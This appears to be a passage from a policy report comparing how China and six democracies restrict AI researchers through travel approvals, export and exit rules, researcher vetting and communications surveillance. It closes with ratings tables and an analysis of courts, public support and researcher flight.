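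An AI accident could still lead to a badly written law, as an epidemic did in South Korea. In June 2015, with MERS spreading, a member of parliament proposed that officials publish patients' routes. The bill passed in a month, with little time for debate about privacy. When COVID-19 arrived five years later, officials followed the law and exposed patients to ridicule. The government and parliament did not work out which details the public needed to know until afterwards.

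## China's controls on AI researchers

China has restricted foreign travel by some of its leading AI researchers since 2025, largely through private instructions. Its laws are public, but most of what outsiders know about how officials treat these researchers comes from anonymous sources. In contrast, South Korea, Israel and Singapore debated pandemic tracking in public, and their courts or parliaments changed parts of it.

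### Travel approvals and surrendered passports

The first reports appeared in early 2025, weeks after the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that rivalled leading American ones despite using much less computing power. According to GZERO Media's *China warns AI executives over US travel*, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that officials in Beijing, Shanghai and Zhejiang province had warned AI leaders to avoid the United States, though they had not banned travel there. The officials reportedly feared that travellers would reveal China's progress, or that American authorities would detain them as leverage in negotiations. Canada had already kept Meng Wanzhou, a Huawei executive, from going home for nearly three years at America's request.

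In March 2025, news outlets reported that DeepSeek staff were handing their passports to the company. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* says the official reason was that their work might give them access to state or commercial secrets. The article dates this a year too late. Companies sometimes present the arrangement as their own policy and sometimes as government guidance.

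The controls seem to have tightened in 2026. On 26 May, Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) reported that people doing advanced AI work at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now needed government approval to travel abroad. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI experts in private firms now required to secure approval* says that some engineers had previously only had to report their trips, and that officials chose people for their importance to China's AI ambitions, not just for their employer or rank. Reuters couldn't immediately verify the report (*China Restricts Overseas Travel for Top AI Talent at Alibaba and DeepSeek*, 2026), and the industry ministry, DeepSeek and Alibaba didn't respond to requests for comment (CryptoRank, *Top Chinese AI talent face new overseas travel restrictions*).

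On 28 September, Bloomberg reported that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives also needed approval to leave China, even for short trips. According to a Ukrainian account, InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026), two sources said officials had already told several people about the requirement, and the government plans to add more people over time. 黃's *怕都跑去美國？* (2026), a Taiwanese account, notes that this isn't a blanket ban on leaving and may not apply to every restricted person's family.

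The approval system described in these reports probably exists. Several people have described it, and China has long restricted nuclear scientists and state-company executives in similar ways. But most later articles repeat Bloomberg's reporting without confirming it, and nobody has published the list of restricted people or a refusal letter. The Next Web suggests that the controls could reach several thousand researchers, but gives no source for the number.

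The clearest individual case is Manus, an AI start-up with Chinese roots that had moved to Singapore. Meta agreed to buy it for about $2 billion. Chinese authorities reportedly barred two Manus co-founders from leaving China while regulators investigated, and the government blocked the deal in April 2026. Bloomberg's sources said the wider travel curbs were not necessarily a response to this case.

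### New rules on exports and exits

Two regulations from the State Council, China's cabinet, took effect in 2026. The outbound investment regulation, in force since 1 July, bars investors from transferring technology whose export China prohibits, and requires permission to transfer technology whose export it restricts. Article 13 extends these rules to knowledge that people carry. It covers sending technical staff abroad, organising people to work there, giving technical guidance across borders and arranging cross-border training. Freshfields' *PRC's First Overarching Outbound Investment Regulation* (2026) compares it to the American deemed export rule.

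Article 13 restricts engineers' work abroad only when it involves controlled technology. The main list of this technology is the *中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录* (2023), a catalogue from the Commerce Ministry (商务部). Since 2020 its restricted section has included systems that recommend content to individual users, which gave Beijing a say in any sale of TikTok. Exporters of restricted technology need a licence, and if the technology is also a state secret, they must first pass a secrecy review under the ministry's *禁止出口限制出口技术管理办法* (2009). An investor who refuses to drop a prohibited investment can be fined up to 1% of the investment's value, and the managers responsible can be personally fined up to 100,000 yuan, about $14,000 (Charltons' *China's 2026 Outbound Investment Regulations* (2026)).

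Under the exit and entry regulation, in force since 15 September, the Commerce Ministry and other central departments can bar citizens from leaving China if they violate export-control, technology-trade or other regulations in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security. The regulation limits some other exit bans to between six months and three years, but sets no limit for this one. Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026) translates the main articles.

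*出境入境管理的新变化与实务提示* (陈, 段 and 解, 2026), a note from the Chinese law firm Han Kun, explains that under the two regulations together, an engineer who takes prohibited technology abroad in breach of the investment rules could lose the right to leave China again. It advises companies to check for this before staff travel, which would make employers responsible for much of the screening.

The September regulation doesn't clearly authorise the approval system that Bloomberg described. The regulation requires a violation, whereas officials reportedly chose people for their strategic value. Song and Guan, also of Han Kun, say that officials can't keep someone in China solely because of their occupation or employer. A police-university professor made a similar point in *New exit-entry rules facilitate lawful cross-border travel, won't restrict normal activities* (2026), an article in the state-run Global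 Times. But in *出入国管理に関する国務院の規定* (2026), CISTEC, a Japanese trade-control body, reads the regulation as a basis for stopping people who may threaten national security even if they haven't broken export rules.

Song and Guan's reading fits the text better, though the words "other regulations" leave officials some discretion. Officials also have an older and broader power under the *Exit and Entry Administration Law of the People's Republic of China* (2012), which lets central departments stop citizens who may endanger national security or interests from leaving the country, whether or not those citizens have broken a rule.

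China's National Immigration Administration told Global Times that the regulation was "by no means intended" to restrict ordinary citizens, and the agency that monitors online discussion posted a similar reassurance, according to ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026). Neither statement addresses researchers who need approval even though they have broken no rule. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, said outsiders would learn how officials use the new powers only once there were cases (The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026)).

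### Secrecy, counter-espionage and the Party

China's State Secrets Law (translated into Japanese in JETRO's *中華人民共和国国家秘密保護法*, 2026) defines a state secret as a matter of national security and interests that officials have classified through a legal procedure. People whose jobs give them access to state secrets need approval to go abroad, and the law can limit their travel for a period after they leave the job. A company's training method, however valuable, would be a state secret only if officials classified it. The employees who worked on it could then come under these rules.

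The Counter-Espionage Law, revised in 2023, lets the Ministry of State Security bar a citizen from leaving China for a set period if the trip might endanger national security or seriously harm national interests. The ministry's 2021 rules, *反间谍安全防范工作规定*, give companies the main responsibility for guarding against espionage among their own staff. Organisations that the ministry designates as especially important must brief employees before foreign trips and interview them afterwards.

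Officials can also reach private companies through the Communist Party. A workplace with at least three Party members is supposed to have a Party branch, and the company must support its activities. A branch can pass on instructions that don't appear in any regulation. In February 2025, Xi Jinping urged AI leaders to keep a "sense of national duty", GZERO Media reported. Party branches may have helped deliver the travel instructions, but that isn't in the reports.

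### What a researcher can contest

Under the September regulation, the authority that imposes an exit ban must tell the person in writing the facts, reasons and legal basis for it, and how to seek redress. It can withhold this notice if giving it could affect national security or a criminal investigation. Officials could easily apply that exception to an AI researcher, who might then learn of the ban only at the border.

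A researcher who does receive a notice can ask the department that imposed the ban to reconsider it, or can challenge it in court. Chinese courts operate under Party leadership, so a judge is unlikely to overrule a central department on national security.

Employees whose employers hold their passports have even less to contest, because there may be no official decision. Song and Guan distinguish an employer's internal approval and custody procedures from a formal exit ban, which border officers enforce. China's passport law forbids people to withhold passports unlawfully, so an employee could in theory complain, but that would mean confronting an employer that might be following government instructions. The Next Web calls the arrangement an informal exit ban without judicial review.

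### Foreign contacts, conferences and papers

A researcher can break Chinese export rules without leaving the country. China's Export Control Law (全国人大常委会, *中华人民共和国出口管制法*, 2020) covers Chinese citizens and organisations that provide controlled goods, services or technical data to foreigners. An engineer who explains controlled technology to a foreign visitor in Beijing could need a licence. Song and Guan advise companies to consider whether conversations, remote access and cloud storage could transfer controlled technology, and to review any joint research that employees plan to do after leaving the company.

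The 2021 counter-espionage rules also require designated organisations to prepare security plans for foreign exchanges and cooperation. Staff who handle secrets or deal with foreigners must tell their employer about matters that affect national security. These duties could discourage harmless contacts, because a researcher may not know which conversations will attract attention. They do not impose a general ban on working with foreigners.

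Conference attendance depends mostly on travel permission. Nusca (2026) notes in *China restricts travel for top AI talent* that universities and other public employers have held some academics' passports for years. A researcher who can't get approval might still present a paper remotely or send a co-author, but would miss the private conversations in which people find collaborators and jobs.

Researchers may not publish state secrets. Under rules from 2018, if a foreign journal requires data from government-funded research, the researchers must first submit the data to their own institution. Officials can also require papers on a particular subject to be reviewed before publication. In April 2020, CNN reported that two Chinese universities had posted notices requiring central approval for papers on the origin of COVID-19. No similar requirement for AI papers appears in the accounts of the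 AI travel curbs, though officials could introduce one without announcing it.

### Does China restrict people more than knowledge?

China produces 23.2% of the world's AI publications, according to Stanford's 2026 AI Index, as reported by The Next Web. Publication counts lag by a year or more, so this share probably predates the first restrictions at DeepSeek and can't be used to judge how the travel curbs affected publishing.

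More recent evidence shows that Chinese companies have kept releasing open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and published its weights on 4 November. A month later it led the open-weight models on an index run by the testing company Artificial Analysis, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026). Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max in November 2026 without releasing the weights, but it may simply have wanted to sell access.

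In leading AI work, China seems to restrict people more than knowledge. This makes sense if the government mainly wants to keep an advantage over the United States. A rival who downloads a model can use and adapt it, but learns little about the failed experiments behind it or what its developer plans next. An engineer who worked on the model knows these things and can keep inventing for a new employer.

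The difference is probably smaller than it looks, because outsiders can count the models that Chinese companies release but not the papers they withhold. The export catalogue and the secrets law also restrict knowledge directly, though officials rarely seem to use them against AI papers.

The travel curbs would do little to contain a dangerous learning algorithm that needs little compute. A researcher who couldn't leave China could still publish it or describe it to a friend abroad. China is trying to keep skilled people at home to build better AI there, and its companies release many of the results publicly. Its experience is therefore much better evidence of how controls on researchers affect their freedom than of whether such controls could keep dangerous AI from spreading.

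### What the curbs achieve and cost

The approval system has probably kept some people in China who would otherwise have left, since it applies to the people foreign companies most want to hire. But no published figures seem to compare departures before and after it began. The Next Web reports that the flow of AI talent to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017. That fall came before the wider curbs, and American policies such as the China Initiative may explain part of it.

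The curbs could also drive people away. Bloomberg and Tom's Hardware suggest that ambitious engineers may leave early in their careers, before they become important enough to restrict. As an invented example, suppose officials restrict 3,000 senior researchers, 2% of whom would otherwise have left each year. The controls keep 60 people a year, but if they also lead an extra 0.5% of 20,000 younger researchers to leave, China loses 100. One senior researcher may matter more than several beginners. But officials would have trouble telling which young engineers had left because of the policy, while they would see the 60 refused applications.

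The effect on returning scientists is just as uncertain. Tom's Hardware expects the controls to discourage Chinese researchers abroad from going home. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy* gives the example of Song-Chun Zhu, who left the University of California in 2020 for a lavishly funded AI institute in Beijing. His case shows the appeal of money and status, but he returned before the controls existed, so it does not show whether researchers would give up the freedom to leave in exchange. Damien Ma, director of the research centre Carnegie China, thinks "carrots are more important than sticks" for keeping talent.

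Nobody has measured morale among the affected researchers. ChinaTechNews' *Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules* (2026) quotes a Beijing resident who became worried about the September regulation after seeing warnings all over social media. The quote is evidence of public anxiety but not of the regulation's effect on AI work. China has no counterpart to Xie and colleagues' survey of scientists in the United States, and researchers who need official approval to travel would have good reason not to answer such a survey frankly.

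People can try to get around the curbs by leaving before officials list them, working remotely for a foreign company or moving a start-up abroad, as Manus did. The family rule may be partly a response to these tactics. *愈管愈寬！中國AI與半導體人才出境管控 傳家人短期旅遊都須上報審批* (吳, 2026) reports speculation that officials want to stop whole households from fleeing. If so, they are restricting spouses and children to control someone else, which is the hardest part of the system to defend because those relatives may know nothing about AI.

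### How American measures compare

China's controls resemble American ones in some ways. Both governments restrict what people may tell foreigners about controlled technology. Americans with security clearances have to report foreign travel, as some Chinese AI engineers did before they needed approval for it. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring licences for Americans who support advanced chipmaking in China, which led some to leave their jobs there. The NSA privately asked companies to pause cryptography research, much as China seems to have issued its travel instructions privately.

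Global Times also points out that the United States can refuse a passport to someone whose activities abroad are likely to seriously damage national security. The Supreme Court upheld a similar power in *Haig v. Agee* (1981), a case about a former CIA officer who was exposing the agency's staff and sources abroad. But in *Aptheker v. Secretary of State* (1964), it struck down a law that denied passports to members of communist organisations, partly because the law applied regardless of what each person knew, did or planned to do abroad. A rule that kept AI researchers in the country because of their skills would have the same fault.

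| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Whom the controls mainly restrict | Chinese citizens, and some of their relatives | Foreign nationals |
| Foreign travel by private researchers | Some reportedly need approval | No approval needed for ordinary travel, though clearance holders must report trips |
| Sharing controlled technology with foreigners | Licence or prohibition, even inside China | Licence for many nationalities, even inside the United States |
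| Reasons for a decision | Written notice, unless officials invoke national security | A passport holder gets reasons and a prompt hearing, but an export order may give no reasons |
| Courts | Under Party leadership | Independent, but often deferential on security |
| What the public can learn | Published laws, and anonymous accounts in foreign media | Published laws, leaks, lawsuits and congressional questions |

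American courts might not protect a researcher better in every case. Legion's lawsuit over the June order ended without a ruling, and judges rarely review the reasons for denying a clearance. But Legion could sue openly, members of Congress could demand an explanation, and newspapers could print the government's letter and named critics' objections. In China, the people who described the travel curbs to Bloomberg would not give their names.

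The largest difference between Chinese and American controls is in the right to leave. A foreign researcher whom the United States shuts out of a laboratory can look for work in another country, but a Chinese researcher who can't get travel approval cannot. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects everyone's freedom to leave any country, subject to limits that are necessary for reasons such as national security. The United States has ratified the covenant, while China signed it in 1998 but has not ratified it. American rules may keep a Chinese AI researcher in California out of sensitive work, and Chinese officials may not let the same researcher leave again after a visit home.

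## How democracies differ in their capacity for these controls

China can restrict its AI researchers without persuading an independent court or winning an election. A democracy has to persuade both judges and voters. It can sustain a control on AI research only if the control passes four tests:

- Courts. The control survives a legal challenge, if necessary after amendment.
- Support. Voters and legislators still back it once the emergency has faded.
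- Machinery. Existing agencies can run it with the staff and skills they have or could soon get.
- Democracy. It leaves elections, the press, the opposition and the courts as free as before, so that people can still get rid of it.

No democracy has tried to contain a learning algorithm, but several already vet researchers, restrict technical knowledge or keep records of communications.

### Vetting researchers in Britain and the Netherlands

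Britain vets foreign researchers through the Academic Technology Approval Scheme (ATAS), which is meant to stop the spread of knowledge useful for advanced weapons. Foreigners who want to study or research a sensitive subject need a certificate before they apply for a visa or start work. The scheme exempts citizens of the European Economic Area, Switzerland and seven other countries, including the United States and Japan. According to the UK government's *UK strategic export controls 2025*, officials approved 28,370 applications in 2025 and refused 1,343. They refused 4% of students and 7% of researchers.

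In January 2026 Seema Malhotra, a Foreign Office minister, told MPs that officials processed 98% of applications within 30 working days, and that applications had doubled since 2017 to about 35,000 a year (Parallel Parliament, 2026). By comparison, a first American Secret clearance takes 197 days on average.

There were 670 late cases between January and mid-November 2025, according to Parallel Parliament's *Academic Technology Approval Scheme* (2025). Wendy Chamberlain, the MP for St Andrews, described waits of up to six months and said that a tenth of ATAS students at the University of St Andrews had their start dates affected. Some of those students may have got their certificates within 30 working days and still missed the start of term.

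Chamberlain also told MPs about a Syrian academic whose father died while officials were processing his visa renewal. He missed the funeral while waiting to hear whether he could travel, then learned that leaving Britain would mean starting his applications again. When Chamberlain rang the Foreign Office's helpline, staff didn't know what ATAS was.

Outsiders can't check whether Britain's Academic Technology Approval Scheme (ATAS) treats nationalities fairly. In a written answer on Parallel Parliament, the government said it doesn't publish decisions by country because ATAS is "country-agnostic", although the exemptions depend on citizenship. In 2012 the Information Rights Tribunal let the Foreign Office withhold, on national security grounds, a breakdown of refusals. ATAS faces little political opposition, partly because many of the people it turns away can't vote in Britain.

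From 2022 the Dutch government wanted to screen all master's students and researchers who worked with sensitive technology, about 8,000 people a year, but it gave up the plan. Pascoe (2026), in *Plan to screen students working with "sensitive tech" scrapped*, explains that ministers included everyone because checking only people from outside the EU would have been discriminatory. Dutch courts had already found that it was discriminatory to exclude Iranian researchers from projects that might involve missile technology.

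In June 2026 the education minister, Rianne Letschert, dropped the plan after experts found that it would not be effective, feasible or proportionate. The system couldn't have handled 8,000 people, it would have cost more than expected, and long waits might have sent researchers to other countries. Letschert gave universities an extra €80 million over five years to take their own precautions. Their checks already stop hundreds of placements a year.

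The Dutch scheme would have made roughly 440 checks per million people a year, about the same as Britain's 430. But Britain has run its scheme, ATAS, since 2007 and attached it to visas, which let it exempt its own citizens and those of friendly countries. The Dutch plan treated people more equally, which made it harder to run. It would also have screened Dutch researchers, including any who were dangerous, whereas ATAS does not screen British ones.

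Letschert is now studying a narrower version, according to 1848.nl's *Stand van zaken haalbaarheidsanalyse screening kennisveiligheid* (2026), which reproduces the opening of a letter to parliament. Silvestri (2026) reports in *Plannen kennisveiligheid* that this version might exempt students and cover fewer subjects.

### Technical knowledge in Australia, Japan and South Korea

Australia makes it a crime to share certain knowledge with some foreigners, even inside the country. The Defence Trade Controls Amendment Act 2024 created three offences, which took effect on 1 March 2025, according to Ai Group, an employers' association. One, which resembles the American deemed export rule, forbids supplying technology on the government's list of military and dual-use items to a foreign person in Australia without a permit. The Australian Department of Defence's *Rules for supplying DSGL technology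 within Australia* (2024) exempts citizens of listed countries and anyone with a security clearance from Australia, Britain, the United States, Canada or New Zealand.

Scientists feared that Australia's export bill would prevent free discussion at international conferences, according to Science|Business' *Australia revises export law that could have hit global research collaboration*. After months of lobbying by universities, parliament exempted fundamental research. The legislation defines this as basic or applied research that is free of security restrictions and whose results people intend to publish or would ordinarily publish (Federal Register of Legislation, 2024).

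The exemption covers technology from such research but doesn't mention software. If Australia added learning algorithms to its list, an academic could probably still explain a new algorithm to a Chinese visitor but might need a permit to hand over the code. The exemption protects academic freedom well, but it leaves the government little power over academics who plan to publish, the people it would most need to stop.

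Japan's law is much narrower. Since 16 May 2025, people who need to see critical economic security information held by the government must consent to and pass a background check. The law covers sectors such as semiconductors and AI. Critics called the checks an unwarranted invasion of privacy, according to Associated Press of Pakistan's *Japan launches economic security clearance system amid privacy woes*.

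Japan's clearance system has started slowly. Jiji Press' *Japan Clears 18 Officials to Handle Economic Security Info* (2026) reports that agencies asked for checks on 217 people in 2025, none of them company employees. Five refused or withdrew consent, and 18 received clearance by the end of the year. Many of the others may still have been waiting, since the law had been in force for less than eight months. But Japan is far from able to vet thousands of private AI researchers, and the law gives it no power over what those researchers discover for themselves.

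South Korea protects commercial technology that it considers vital to its security or economy. The industry ministry keeps a list of national core technologies, which had 75 entries in 13 fields before a revision in July 2024, according to asialaw. Under amendments described in Chambers and Partners' *Amendments to Act on Prevention of Divulgence and Protection of Industrial Technology*, officials can require a company to find out whether it holds a listed technology, and a company that does must register.

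The amended law took effect on 22 July 2025, and police began a 100-day crackdown two days later, according to Financial News' *National Police Agency, 100-Day Intensive Crackdown* (2025). Prosecutors now have less to prove, and it is an offence to broker a leak or entice someone into one. Companies can be fined up to 6.5 billion won (more than $4 million).

Police referred 27 overseas leak cases for prosecution in 2024, up from nine in 2021, and 20 of the 27 involved China, according to Asia Business Daily's *Both Technology "Exports" and "Leakage" Now Go Through Law Firms*. The rise could be due to more leaks, more policing or both. The law works best for a chip process that a known company has spent years developing. Officials couldn't list a learning algorithm before they knew it existed, and by then its inventor might have posted it online.

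### Britain's surveillance law

Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016 gives the government much of the power it would need to monitor AI developers' activity. The government can make internet companies keep records for up to 12 months of the services their customers connect to. Intelligence agencies can collect communications in bulk and hack into equipment. A minister usually issues the warrants for this, and a current or former senior judge must approve them. This "double lock" dealt with the main fault the European Court of Human Rights found in Britain's earlier law.

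The civil-rights group Liberty challenged the act, and in April 2018 the High Court held that the act's rules on keeping communications data broke EU law, because officials could get the data for purposes other than fighting serious crime and without independent approval. The judges gave the government about six months to change the rules. The government changed them but kept the power to require that communications data be stored.

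The act also lets ministers secretly order companies to maintain the ability to remove encryption, and forbids them to reveal the order. In February 2025 newspapers reported that Apple had received such an order covering its users' encrypted backups. Apple then withdrew its strongest backup encryption from British customers, but could not say whether the reports were true. A government could try to use similar orders to get computing records from cloud companies. Voters would have trouble judging such a power, because they learn of individual orders mainly through leaks.

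### Fourteen years of American phone records

In October 2001, weeks after the September 11 attacks, President George W. Bush secretly authorised the NSA to collect records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. The records included numbers, times and durations, but not what people said. From 2006 the programme relied on the Patriot Act, which let the government demand business records relevant to an investigation. A secret court approved the collection and renewed its approval about every 90 days, after hearing only the government's side.

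The public learned of the programme in June 2013, when the *Guardian* published one of the court's orders, which Edward Snowden had leaked. Officials said NSA surveillance had helped disrupt 54 terrorist plots or other activities, but most of those cases had depended on a different programme.

In January 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal watchdog, reported that it had found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the phone records changed the outcome of an investigation. In seven years they had arguably helped identify one previously unknown terrorism suspect. He wasn't planning an attack, and the board thought the FBI might have found him anyway. Defenders replied that the records also helped rule out links between foreign plotters and people in America.

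Courts and Congress then ended the programme fairly quickly. In May 2015 a federal appeals court held that the Patriot Act had never authorised it. Congress passed a replacement in June, and bulk collection stopped in November. Under the new law, phone companies kept the records, and the NSA could request those connected to a suspect. Even so, the agency received 534 million records in 2017 from orders aimed at 40 targets. It later abandoned the system after technical problems, and the legal authority for it lapsed in 2020.

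American institutions corrected the mistake, but it took them 14 years, nearly 12 of which passed before the leak. The court and the congressional committees that knew about the programme had let it continue, and ordinary people couldn't sue over a programme they had never heard of. The board could publicly assess the programme's usefulness only after the leak. The board is also a fragile safeguard. It lost its quorum in January 2025, when President Trump removed three of its members.

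A secret system for monitoring AI developers could last a long time without finding anything. To reveal this sooner, a legislature could require officials to publish annual figures on how many people they had monitored, how many projects they had investigated and how many of those projects were dangerous. Evaders would learn very little from these totals.

### Ratings for six democracies

The table applies the tests of courts, machinery and support to the four kinds of control. The ratings are judgements, based partly on how each country has handled similar powers. "High" means the government would find the control easier to sustain, not that the control is a good idea. The table leaves out the test of democracy because the result depends more on how a country drafts a particular law.

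| Control | Country | Legal room | Machinery | Likely support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying research | United States | Low: courts presume prior restraints invalid | High: agencies already classify nuclear and military work | Medium: security fears compete with a strong free-speech tradition |
| | Britain | Medium: judges can't strike down an Act of Parliament | Medium: secrecy law mainly covers government work | Medium: security laws usually pass, but universities would object |
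| | Australia | High: no national bill of rights | Medium: permits cover listed technology | Low: universities won an exemption for open research |
| | Japan | Low: the constitution guarantees academic freedom | Low: only 20 designations in 2025, all of government information | Low: a 2013 secrecy law led to large protests |
| | South Korea | Medium: the constitution allows limits for national security | High: officials already list core technologies | High: parliament keeps toughening the law on leaks |
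| | Netherlands | Low: EU law protects research | Low: officials are still deciding which subjects are sensitive | Low: the minister is considering a shorter list |
| Vetting researchers | United States | Medium: courts defer on government secrets, less on private jobs | High: millions of people are already under vetting | Medium: spy cases build support, failed prosecutions reduce it |
| | Britain | High: visa rules provide the power | High: about 30,000 decisions a year | High: MPs mostly object to delays |
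| | Australia | High: the 2024 act is in force | Medium: the new permit rules have a short record | Medium: universities welcomed the amended act |
| | Japan | Medium: the law requires consent | Low: 18 people cleared in 2025 | Medium: few officials refuse, but critics fear for privacy |
| | South Korea | Medium: the leak law mainly covers holders of listed technology | Medium: officials know the main companies, but not independent researchers | High: most leak cases involve China |
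| | Netherlands | Low: checks by nationality risk discrimination rulings | Low: the system couldn't handle 8,000 people a year | Medium: ministers still want some screening |
| Device scanning | United States | Low: home searches generally need a warrant | Low: no agency does this routinely | Low: Apple dropped even a narrow plan |
| | Britain | Medium: a 2023 law allows scanning orders for abuse images | Low: no proven tool for encrypted services | Low: the reported Apple order met strong opposition |
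| | Australia | Medium: companies must help investigators, but not create "systemic" weaknesses | Low: help comes case by case | Low: companies and rights groups fought that law |
| | Japan | Low: the constitution protects secret communication | Low: no similar system | Low: even voluntary checks raised privacy fears |
| | South Korea | Low: the constitution protects private communication | Medium: platforms filter open chats for illegal videos | Low: users called the filtering censorship |
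| | Netherlands | Low: European rulings protect content | Low: no similar system | Low: the government opposed EU scanning orders |
| Monitoring activity | United States | Medium: usage records get little protection, content much more | High: the NSA and large cloud companies have the skills | Low: exposure ended bulk phone records |
| | Britain | High: the 2016 act allows bulk collection | High: agencies have long experience | Medium: the main parties backed the act |
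| | Australia | High: phone companies must keep records for two years | Medium: agencies use phone records, not computing logs | Medium: the main parties backed that rule |
| | Japan | Medium: a 2025 cyber law covers traffic with foreign countries | Low: agencies are still setting up the system | Medium: fear of cyberattacks helps |
| | South Korea | Medium: the top court upheld tracing, but for an epidemic | High: officials can quickly get phone and card records | Medium: people accepted tracing but resented exposure |
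| | Netherlands | Medium: European rulings allow some record-keeping | Medium: the agencies are capable but smaller | Low: voters narrowly rejected an interception law in 2018 |

Britain could probably sustain vetting and activity monitoring for longer than the other five democracies, and South Korea could do the most to keep companies' knowledge secret. The United States has the strongest machinery for these controls but the least freedom to stop publication. Device scanning has little support in any of the six, though a disaster could change that.

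New laws could also change the ratings. Nieuws.nl's *Zorgen in Kamer over toezicht AIVD en MIVD-wet* (2026) describes a Dutch bill that would give the intelligence services much more freedom. Some members of parliament fear it would weaken oversight, while the government calls the oversight "robust".

### Do strong courts prevent these controls or preserve them?

Some of this evidence suggests that countries with strong courts can't sustain such controls. Dutch ministers designed a scheme too large to run because they expected a narrower one to be discriminatory. European judges have repeatedly cut back general data retention, and American judges would probably block a ban on publishing papers. A government that expects to lose in court may also make private requests instead, as the NSA did, in which case no court rules on the matter.

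The opposite claim is that strong courts make such controls last. The High Court told the British government what to fix, and the power to retain data survived. South Korea's pandemic tracing also survived review. People have more reason to accept monitoring if a judge can stop officials from abusing it. A court had also approved the American phone programme, but it sat in secret and heard only one side, so its approval did little to reassure the public after the leak.

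Courts tend to uphold controls that affect a limited group for a stated reason and to cut back those that affect everyone. Strong courts therefore help a government as long as it can rely on limited controls, but they would become a serious obstacle if cheap AI training led it to monitor much of the population.

A country with weaker courts could keep broad monitoring going for longer, but its people would have less protection if officials used the system against journalists or the opposition. Its monitoring would be the most likely to survive legal challenges while failing to meet democratic standards.

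### Researchers who leave

A control that works at home may move research abroad. Chamberlain told MPs that some researchers and students had withdrawn ATAS applications and gone to other countries, and that large companies had left university projects because they couldn't wait. These reports came from universities that want faster decisions, and nobody gave a total. But the Dutch government counted the same risk as a drawback of its own plan.

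Democracies have few acceptable ways to make researchers stay. The Australian Institute of International Affairs published a piece arguing against copying China's travel curbs, on the grounds that scientists come to open countries partly because they can leave. The piece recommends better funding and, where the public has paid for someone's training, perhaps repayment clauses, cooling-off periods or a duty to report later jobs. These conditions are milder than an exit ban, but a long cooling-off period could still keep someone out of their field for years.

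Suppose a country has 30% of the people who could develop a dangerous algorithm, and it bans the work. If they all obey, the number of people doing the work worldwide falls by 30%. If half move abroad and continue, it falls by only 15%. The effect could be smaller still if the people who leave are the most determined, or if their new country guards its research less well.

Allies could reduce this problem by adopting similar rules and recognising one another's checks, as Australia does with security clearances from four other countries. Researchers could then move within the group without a second investigation, and would gain less by moving to avoid the rules. But people rejected by one ally might be shut out of all of them, perhaps because of a single mistake, and would have a strong reason to move outside the group. If training needed only a few chips, one permissive country with a small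 number of capable researchers could defeat the arrangement.
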